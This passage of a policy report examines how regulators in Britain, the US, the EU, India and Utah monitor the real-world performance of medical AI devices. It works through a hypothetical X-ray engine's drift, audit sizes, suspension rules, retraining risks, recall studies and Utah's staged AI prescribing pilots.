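- Draft guidance on how makers should manage changes to AI devices is due by December 2026.
- A consultation on which products count as AI devices, and in which risk class, will begin in 2027.

The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) confirms that the MHRA opened applications for Phase 3 on the day of the response. The Phase 3 results will inform later guidance, so routine performance reports will probably not begin soon.

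MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* notes that the effect of a change to an AI engine may become apparent only after hospitals have used it for some time. One answer is a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which the maker sets out before deployment which changes it may make, within what limits and how it will check them. It can then make those changes without a full reassessment. British law does not yet formally provide for these plans, although the MHRA supports them.

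### The United States

The FDA can already approve such plans. A plan for the X-ray engine might let the maker retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that sensitivity stayed at least 90% and specificity at least 95% on a fixed set of test images. The FDA expects the plan to cover how the maker will monitor the updated engine in use. But the maker keeps the monitoring data, so an approved plan does not give the FDA weekly data on the engine. The plan also covers only changes the maker intends to make, which do not include a hospital's installation of a new scanner.

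Otherwise the FDA relies mainly on incident reports. Makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could do such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report such deaths to the FDA and the maker, and such injuries to the maker. They do not have to report malfunctions.

A gradual decline in accuracy is hard to report through this system. The American Hospital Association (AHA) told the FDA that the agency's reporting tool has categories only for malfunctions, injury and death. An engine with a sensitivity of 90% is expected to miss one diseased patient in ten, so no single miss proves that it has malfunctioned. The decline appears only in the proportion of misses, which a form about one patient cannot capture. The AHA suggested adding fields for the stability of the algorithm and for differences between the training data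 and the patients a hospital sees. These would make the reports more informative, but a hospital could fill them in only if it were already monitoring its engine.

The FDA can demand more in particular cases. Section 522 of the main US law on drugs and devices lets it order a maker to collect and analyse data on a device already on sale, for example when a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. Such an order could require the maker to report the device's sensitivity at each hospital, which is far more than an incident report contains, but the FDA has to know which device to ask about.

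On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) lists the topics, which include performance measures, data sources, monitoring tools, triggers for reassessing a device and how people and AI work together. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*, the agency also wanted strategies for detecting changes in inputs and outputs. Such changes are close to the signals a ministry would watch. The request closed on December 1, 2025, and imposed no duties.

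### ECRI's contract with the FDA

A year later the FDA hired ECRI, a US non-profit that works on patient safety and evaluates medical technology, to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract at a conference in Las Vegas on November 18, 2026. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build the framework, which should measure how devices perform over time. Schabacker did not give a timetable, the contract's value or the names of any hospitals.

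Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, describes a much larger project, in which ECRI will build a nationwide surveillance system, analyse more than 12 months of data, publish interactive dashboards and recruit hospitals until March 2027. He does not cite a contract or an FDA document for these details, so Schabacker's description is safer to rely on. It describes a framework that is still in development and that hospitals have no duty to join.

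Because recruitment is voluntary, the hospitals that take part are likely to have good data systems and staff with time to spare, so their engines may work better than those elsewhere. The framework will be more informative if ECRI includes some small hospitals and pays for the extra work.

ECRI has separately expanded its network for reporting medical device problems to include AI, and has begun to receive reports. It investigates incidents in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error and shares its findings with whoever sent the report. This could uncover faults that do not fit the FDA's categories, but it cannot show how common they are, because a count of reports does not include the total number of times the tools were used.

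### India tests engines before hospitals use them

In February 2026, India's health ministry launched the Strategy for AI in Healthcare for India (SAHI), a national policy on how to develop, validate, deploy and monitor AI in health care. SAHI is guidance, so it does not by itself oblige hospitals to send performance data to anyone. The Medical Devices Rules of 2017 are binding, and they require a company licensed to make or import a device to report any suspected unexpected serious adverse event within 15 days. India's regulator, like the others, therefore receives incident reports but no routine data.

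The second initiative, BODH, is a benchmarking platform that the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur developed with the National Health Authority, the agency that runs India's digital health programme. Developers use it to test their models on Indian health data without receiving the data. This addresses a weakness of many engines, whose makers trained and tested them on patients from other countries.

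A benchmark needs cases with known answers, which can come from stored records but not from this week's scans. BODH therefore suits testing before deployment but is a poor way to monitor an engine afterwards. If an X-ray engine found 90% of the diseased patients in a benchmark in 2026 and its software never changed, it would find the same 90% in that benchmark in 2028, even if new scanners had cut its sensitivity to 80% in half the country's hospitals. Testing every update on the platform would catch some bad versions. To detect drift, India would have to keep adding recent, labelled cases from hospitals that use the engine, which would make the platform part of a monitoring system.

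### Should the law require more?

The best argument for stronger duties is that makers, hospitals and regulators each hold only part of the necessary information. The Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality*, a response to the evidence the National Commission gathered, calls for moving from passive incident reports to tracking how hospitals use an engine, what happens to patients and how the engine is expected to fail. HTN reports that 73% of respondents to the Commission's research thought the current framework insufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 65% wanted more surveillance after sale.

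Earlier approval strengthens the argument for monitoring. In *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, Flashman (2026) describes the recommendations as shifting the balance of evidence towards the period after sale. If regulators require less proof before sale, monitoring has to supply the rest. A country that introduced staged authorisation but never paid for the monitoring would leave its patients less protected than they are today.

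Money is the obvious obstacle. In *Sharp focus*, Harvey (2026) argues that the new duties will benefit patients only if governments enforce and fund them. The NHS's capacity to monitor AI is "the real test", according to Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, a British charity that did research for the Commission.

In the running example, measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points takes 2,770 random scans per engine. If the law required a national audit of 50 engines on that scale every quarter, radiologists would spend about 4,600 hours on each round, or roughly eleven full-time posts. Auditing only the ten riskiest engines would take about two posts. This workload is a good reason to match the duty to the risk, as both the Commission and the AHA recommend, but a much weaker reason to excuse the other 40 engines from sending weekly counts, which software can produce automatically.

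*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), from the US think tank Paragon Health Institute, proposes narrowing the duty further, so that the FDA scrutinises a device's performance only where there are objective concerns about the consistency of its output. This would spare most makers the expense, but if no one collects routine data, the concerns will come from incident reports, which are poor at revealing missed disease. England's health regulator found false declarations even among hospitals it had picked at random, so a purely targeted approach would overlook some problems. Collecting basic counts for every engine and studying in detail only the few that look unusual would keep most of the savings.

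Makers object on different grounds, saying they already do this work. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes them as saying that US quality rules already cover feedback, complaints, faulty products and improvement. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, called the FDA's interest in drift "timely and essential" but wants makers to handle it through these existing systems. Makers have a point about procedure, since a second system with its own paperwork would add little. But a complaints process begins when a customer complains, and hospitals rarely know which patients an engine has missed. The FDA could keep the existing system and specify what data makers must put into it.

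The effect on innovation is harder to judge. A fixed cost is harder for a small company to bear. If monitoring cost $200,000 a year, a maker supplying 20 hospitals would spend $10,000 per hospital, while one supplying 200 would spend $1,000. Small makers might then sell their businesses to large companies or avoid countries with strict rules. But staged authorisation could let them start selling their products sooner, and industry bodies broadly welcomed the Commission's report. None of the evidence for either effect comes from a country that has tried mandatory performance reports.

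Duplication is the complaint that governments can do most about. The charity Patient Safety Learning reports that people who gave evidence to the Commission wanted surveillance to be stronger and oversight to be less duplicated and fragmented. The AI Act already lets makers include the monitoring it requires in their plan under the device rules, which removes some of their double work. It does less for hospitals, where staff may have to report the same fault to the maker, the regulator and a voluntary network such as ECRI's.

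A ministry can reduce this burden without a new law. The Commission recommends that contracts between makers and health care providers set out each side's duties after deployment, so that front-line staff do not carry all of them. A purchasing contract could require the engine to produce the weekly record automatically and send it to both the ministry and the maker. The maker would then know how many scans were processed for each incident reported, which it needs for a meaningful trend test, and the hospital would have nothing extra to fill in.

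## What should a regulator do when a signal appears?

Suppose one hospital in the X-ray example reports 135 flags per 1,000 scans, above its upper limit of 120. If the ministry switches the engine off at once, the hospital may lose a working tool during an outbreak. But about 170 healthy people may have unnecessary tests if the engine is faulty and the ministry waits a month for a full audit. A few checks, starting with the easiest, can usually establish within days whether the engine is faulty.

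### Investigating 135 flags

The hospital first checks the data feed. If somebody had lowered the threshold, or the image server had sent the emergency department's scans twice, the flag rate would rise without new disease or a fault in the engine. The hospital finds 1,000 separate examinations, and the threshold and software version have not changed since last month.

The ministry then compares sites and versions. The other 19 hospitals, including those with the same version, still average about 92 flags, so a bad update is unlikely to be the cause. A local outbreak remains possible.

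Next, the hospital breaks the flags down by age, ward and scanner. It finds a large difference between scanners:

| | Scans | Flags | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older scanners | 600 | 55 | 9.2% |
| New scanner | 400 | 80 | 20.0% |

The new scanner produced 80 flags, more than seven standard deviations above the 37 expected at the usual rate. But the scanner may not be at fault, because the hospital may be using it for its sickest patients.

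A fast labelled audit can show whether the new scanner's extra flags come from sicker patients or false alarms. A radiologist who does not know the engine's answers reads 30 of the scanner's flagged scans mixed with 30 unflagged ones, which takes about two hours. About 24 of the 30 flagged scans should show disease if sicker patients explain the extra flags, but only about 7 if false alarms do.

The engine may also be missing more disease on the new scanner. To find out, a radiologist can read all 320 of that scanner's unflagged scans in under 11 hours. Those scans should include about 2 patients whose disease the engine missed if its sensitivity is still the usual 90%, and about 10 if it has fallen to 50%. If the radiologist finds 2, the harm is about 43 extra false alarms a week, with no sign of extra missed disease.

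The ministry can now stop sending the new scanner's images to the engine and let it keep reading the other 600 scans a week. Radiologists would read the new scanner's 400 scans themselves, which would take about 13 hours a week.

The maker may then propose a separate threshold for the new scanner. A return to 92 flags would not prove that the new threshold worked, because one set too high could produce the same count by missing more patients. One week's scans from the new scanner include about 380 healthy people, enough to measure specificity to within about 2 points. Measuring sensitivity to within 5 points would take seven weeks, because each week's scans include only about 20 diseased patients. Pooling scans from other hospitals with the same scanner model would be faster.

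### Choosing an action

| Action | Usual speed | Legal basis | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to users | Hours to days | The maker's duty to warn, or the regulator's own alert | Staff may ignore it, or distrust a sound engine |
| Changed threshold | Days | A change by the maker within its approval | Fewer false alarms usually mean more missed disease |
| Mandatory human review | Days | The ministry's instruction or a contract | Uses staff time, and readers may copy the engine |
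| Suspension at one site | Minutes to hours | The hospital's control of its own services | Patients lose the engine's help |
| Return to an earlier version | Hours to days | The contract and the earlier version's approval | Old faults and security holes return |
| Retraining | Months | A change by the maker, often with new approval | New errors |
| Recall | Days to months | The maker's decision or a regulator's order | Affects hospitals where the engine works well |
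| Fine | Months to years | A breach of the law | Does nothing for current patients |

National warnings can be quick too. According to ECRI's *FDA expanded its Early Alert pilot communication program for medical devices*, the FDA extended its early alerts to all types of medical device in September 2025. The FDA can issue an early alert about a potentially serious risk before deciding whether the problem warrants a recall. In the example, the ministry should warn other hospitals with the same scanner model on the day of the audit, because a warning takes little effort and their engines may have the same problem.

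Returning to an earlier version works only if an update caused the fault. Here the scanner changed, not the engine, so the old version would probably raise similar false alarms. After a bad update, going back may be the best choice if the contract requires the maker to keep the old version available and secure.

Human review offers less protection than it seems to. Health Data Management reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, made this point about AI-assisted X-ray reading. A hospital can require a clinician to look at each image, but if the clinician only glances at it, nobody knows how often reviewers catch serious errors. Reviewers may also follow the engine's mistakes, as many readers did in the mammography experiment. A regulator that orders human review should therefore test it, for example by giving reviewers stored scans with known engine errors and counting how many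 of the errors they catch.

Recalled software can stay in hospitals, because under US rules a maker's patch for a fault may count as a recall. Fines are too slow to stop a current fault, but they can give makers a reason to report the next one. Regulators should fine makers for concealing problems rather than for falling accuracy, or makers will have a reason not to measure accuracy at all.

### What the authorities can order

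In the United States, makers carry out most recalls voluntarily. If the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, it can order the maker to stop distributing it and to tell hospitals to stop using it. After offering the maker a hearing, the agency can require a recall. It can also order a warning to users, ask a court for a seizure or an injunction, and seek civil penalties.

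In the EU, national authorities enforce the device rules and must require a maker to correct any unacceptable risk they find. If the maker does not do so in time, the authority can restrict, withdraw or recall the device in its own country, and other member states have two months to object. Each country sets its own fines for breaches of the device rules. When the AI Act's duties start to apply to medical devices in August 2028, makers that breach them will face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small companies. The Act will also require a hospital to suspend use of an engine if the hospital has reason to believe that using it as instructed creates a risk to health or safety.

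Britain's main enforcement powers come from the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021. Authorities can serve a compliance notice that requires a company to correct a breach, a suspension notice that halts supply for up to six months, or a safety notice that restricts a device's availability to protect health. Ignoring a notice is an offence. The National Commission wants stronger enforcement, including financial penalties for makers that break the law. According to HTN, the Commission also wants health departments to work together so that patients who receive substandard care involving AI have access to redress.

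These powers mostly concern the maker or the product, so they don't fit the example well. The X-ray engine works at 19 hospitals and on most scans at the twentieth, and a national recall would remove it from all 20. The ministry runs the hospitals, so it can act more precisely. Where the ministry and the regulator are separate bodies, they should agree in advance that the ministry handles local faults and gives the regulator evidence of any fault that might affect other hospitals.

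### Who can switch the engine off and on again?

Schabacker said health systems should decide who has the authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management divides this authority into the power to override the engine immediately, to suspend it across a unit and to declare it safe to use again.

For the X-ray engine, any doctor should be able to override a single result. The senior radiologist on duty, including at night, should be able to suspend the engine at that hospital without asking the maker or the ministry. Restarting it should take more evidence than stopping it. The head of radiology and the ministry's monitoring team could approve a restart together after they have seen the audit results. They also need a deadline for this review, such as seven days, so that a sound engine does not stay off just because nobody has reviewed it.

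Health Data Management suggests drills and incident reviews to test such a plan. A drill would be especially useful for the autonomous engine described earlier, which reports about 475 scans a week as normal at each hospital. Switching it off at all 20 hospitals would give radiologists about 317 more hours of reading a week, the work of nearly eight full-time posts. A ministry that hasn't arranged cover for this work can't safely suspend the engine, even if it has the legal power to do so.

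### Setting the trigger in advance

Sconfienza (2026), in *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention*, recommends that each monitoring plan have an owner and "stop rules". To write such a rule, a ministry has to compare the harm from a faulty engine with the harm from switching off a sound one. Two quantities are enough for a simple version:

- C, the extra patients missed each week if the hospital switches off a sound engine
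- H, the extra patients missed each week if it leaves a faulty engine on

If p is the probability that the engine is faulty, suspension does less harm than continued use when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C. This gives the rule

suspend if p > C ÷ (C + H)

The answer depends heavily on how well staff would manage without the engine. The table shows three cases for one hospital with 50 diseased patients a week:

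| Missed with a sound engine | Missed without the engine | Missed with a faulty engine | Suspend if the chance of a fault exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | 67% |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | Never |

In the last case, the faulty engine misses twice as many patients as a sound one but still fewer than the staff would miss alone. This can happen if a hospital has cut its reading staff or if its doctors are out of practice. The hospital should keep the engine running while repairing it, or find more readers before switching it off. The University of Michigan's pause of its sepsis alerts carried a similar risk. Nurses were overloaded, but some of the alerts may have been helping patients.

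A signal alone will rarely justify suspension. Suppose the ministry's 3,000 weekly charts produce 8 false alarms and detect 2 real faults. Any one signal then has a 20% chance of being real, below the 33% in the first row. Suspending the engine during a two-day audit would cause about 1.1 extra missed diagnoses on average and prevent about 0.6. The ministry should therefore leave the engine on and audit it quickly. Stronger evidence, such as the engine attaching results to the wrong patients, can justify stopping it at once.

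To include false alarms, the ministry has to decide how many are as bad as one missed patient. This is a value judgement, and doctors and patients should help make it. Suppose the ministry chooses ten. Suppose also that radiologists working alone would miss 10 of the 50 diseased patients but raise no more false alarms than a sound engine. The 43 extra false alarms a week in the example then count as 4.3 missed patients. Suspending the whole engine would remove them but add 5 missed patients, so it would do slightly more harm than good. Withdrawing only the new scanner's images would remove the same false alarms and add 2 missed patients, which supports the narrower remedy.

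These figures will be uncertain, particularly the number of patients staff would miss alone. Before anything goes wrong, the ministry can estimate that number by having radiologists read a sample of scans without the engine. It should then write down which evidence leads to which action, who takes it and by when. A rule agreed in advance is harder for a maker to bargain over, and it means a hospital manager doesn't have to build a new case for each shutdown.

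### Why retraining can introduce new errors

Retraining an engine that handles a new scanner badly also changes its answers on scans from older scanners, because it uses the same internal calculation for every scan. Suppose the maker retrains the X-ray engine mainly on images from the new scanner. Specificity on that scanner returns to 95%, but sensitivity on the older scanners falls from 90% to 80%. The hospital then misses 3 more patients a week, while its flag count falls to about 90 and looks normal.

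Retraining can preserve the engine's old mistakes if the new labels come from doctors who saw its answers, or only from patients it flagged. It can also raise or lower all the scores, so the old threshold and calibration map may no longer be right.

*Regulatory insights from 27 years of artificial intelligence* found that software changes, including design changes, contributed substantially to recalls of AI devices. This gives some support for caution about changes in general, but the study does not isolate retraining, so the size of that risk remains unclear.

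A retrained engine needs much the same tests as a new one. The maker should test it on labelled scans that it did not use for training, report results separately for each scanner and patient group, and choose the threshold using a different set of scans. The hospital can then run the new version silently beside the old one for a few weeks and have experts read the scans on which the two disagree. The ministry should release it to a few hospitals first and keep the old version ready to restore. A predetermined change control plan can shorten the paperwork, but the tests are still necessary.

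### What is known about recalls

Recalls are the best-documented form of action against AI devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices the FDA had authorized through November 2024. Sixty of them, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recall events. MedTech Dive reports that diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, followed by delayed or lost function, and that about 43% of recalls came within a year of authorization.

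That early peak is a reason to monitor new engines most closely in their first year. The peak may be exaggerated, because recently authorized devices haven't been in use long enough to have a late recall. The study also found that recalls mostly involved products without clinical validation.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), which covers 903 devices, found a similar pattern. Recalls were more likely when information about supporting clinical studies was missing. This does not prove that more studies would prevent recalls, since a maker that discloses little may be careless in other ways. Incorrect device use was associated with an estimated recall rate 3.3 times as high, but the 95% interval runs from 0.97 to 10.71, so the true difference could be very large or nonexistent. If the link is real, some faults may need better training or clearer instructions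 rather than new software.

Neither study can show how many faulty engines stayed in use, because a recall happens only after somebody has found a fault.

### Utah's staged pilots of AI prescribing

Utah has published one of the clearest examples of oversight rules agreed in advance. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax particular state rules for one company for up to 12 months, with possible extensions, if the agency that regulates the field also signs the agreement. Under such agreements, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, and Nolla Health's AI can issue first prescriptions for topical acne treatments.

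Both pilots reduce physicians' checks in stages. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) gives the figures for Doctronic. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports the three stages for Nolla.

| Physicians' role | Doctronic, original terms | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
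| Approve every prescription before it is issued | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Review decisions afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Check a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A sample each week |

These numbers are small for detecting rare harm. Even if physicians found no serious errors in the first stage, the true rate could be as high as 3% for Nolla and 1.2% for Doctronic.

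The state's own account of Nolla's stages is stricter. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two physicians must independently approve each prescription at first. The company can apply to move on only after physicians and the AI agree at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases, with no missed "hard stops" (rules that block a prescription, for example during pregnancy). The difference between the two accounts matters to anyone who wants to copy the scheme, because advancing on evidence is safer than advancing when a patient count is reached.

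The same document requires the company to report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours. The AI then automatically loses its autonomy, and physicians return to checking every prescription. This protects patients without cutting off their access to treatment. The safeguard still relies on somebody noticing the harm, so the routine samples remain important.

Utah also receives regular figures, which most regulators of medical AI do not. Doctronic must report each month how many renewals its AI accepted and denied, how many of these decisions physicians reviewed and how often they agreed with the AI. The office can end the agreement at any time for any reason. Because the company has only temporary permission, the office does not have to prove that the product is dangerous, as the FDA would to order a recall. A ministry could put similar terms in its purchasing contracts.

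Doctronic's early results cover five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget reports that the AI passed the other 28% of cases to a physician. At these rates, physicians would disagree with about 65 of the AI's 720 renewal recommendations per 1,000 requests.

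*Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that agreement rose to 97% after a second review. Utah's procedure sends disagreements for further review, so the second review can turn a disagreement into an agreement but will not find cases in which the AI and the first physician made the same mistake. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review.

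On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused the next day. In Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials explained that the board has only an advisory role and that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Physician approval was a reasonable ground for continuing at that stage, provided the physicians were checking carefully, but it would not apply once the AI could issue renewals alone.

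The state has since narrowed the pilot by removing two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from Doctronic's list. It also now requires each group of medications to reach 250 prescriptions of its own before leaving the first stage. Under the old rule, many simple renewals could have allowed the AI to start renewing a riskier drug that physicians had hardly checked. In May, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the AI should also need access to patients' existing health records.

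Nolla's pilot began only in October 2026 and runs for a year. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports the company's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in earlier real cases. The state's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla allows outside auditors to examine case data without patients' names, which should be a better test than the company's own figure.

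Federal authority over these pilots is less clear. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's AI is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review. Utah cannot waive federal law. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in the renewal pilot, so for now the decision to stop it is mainly the state's.
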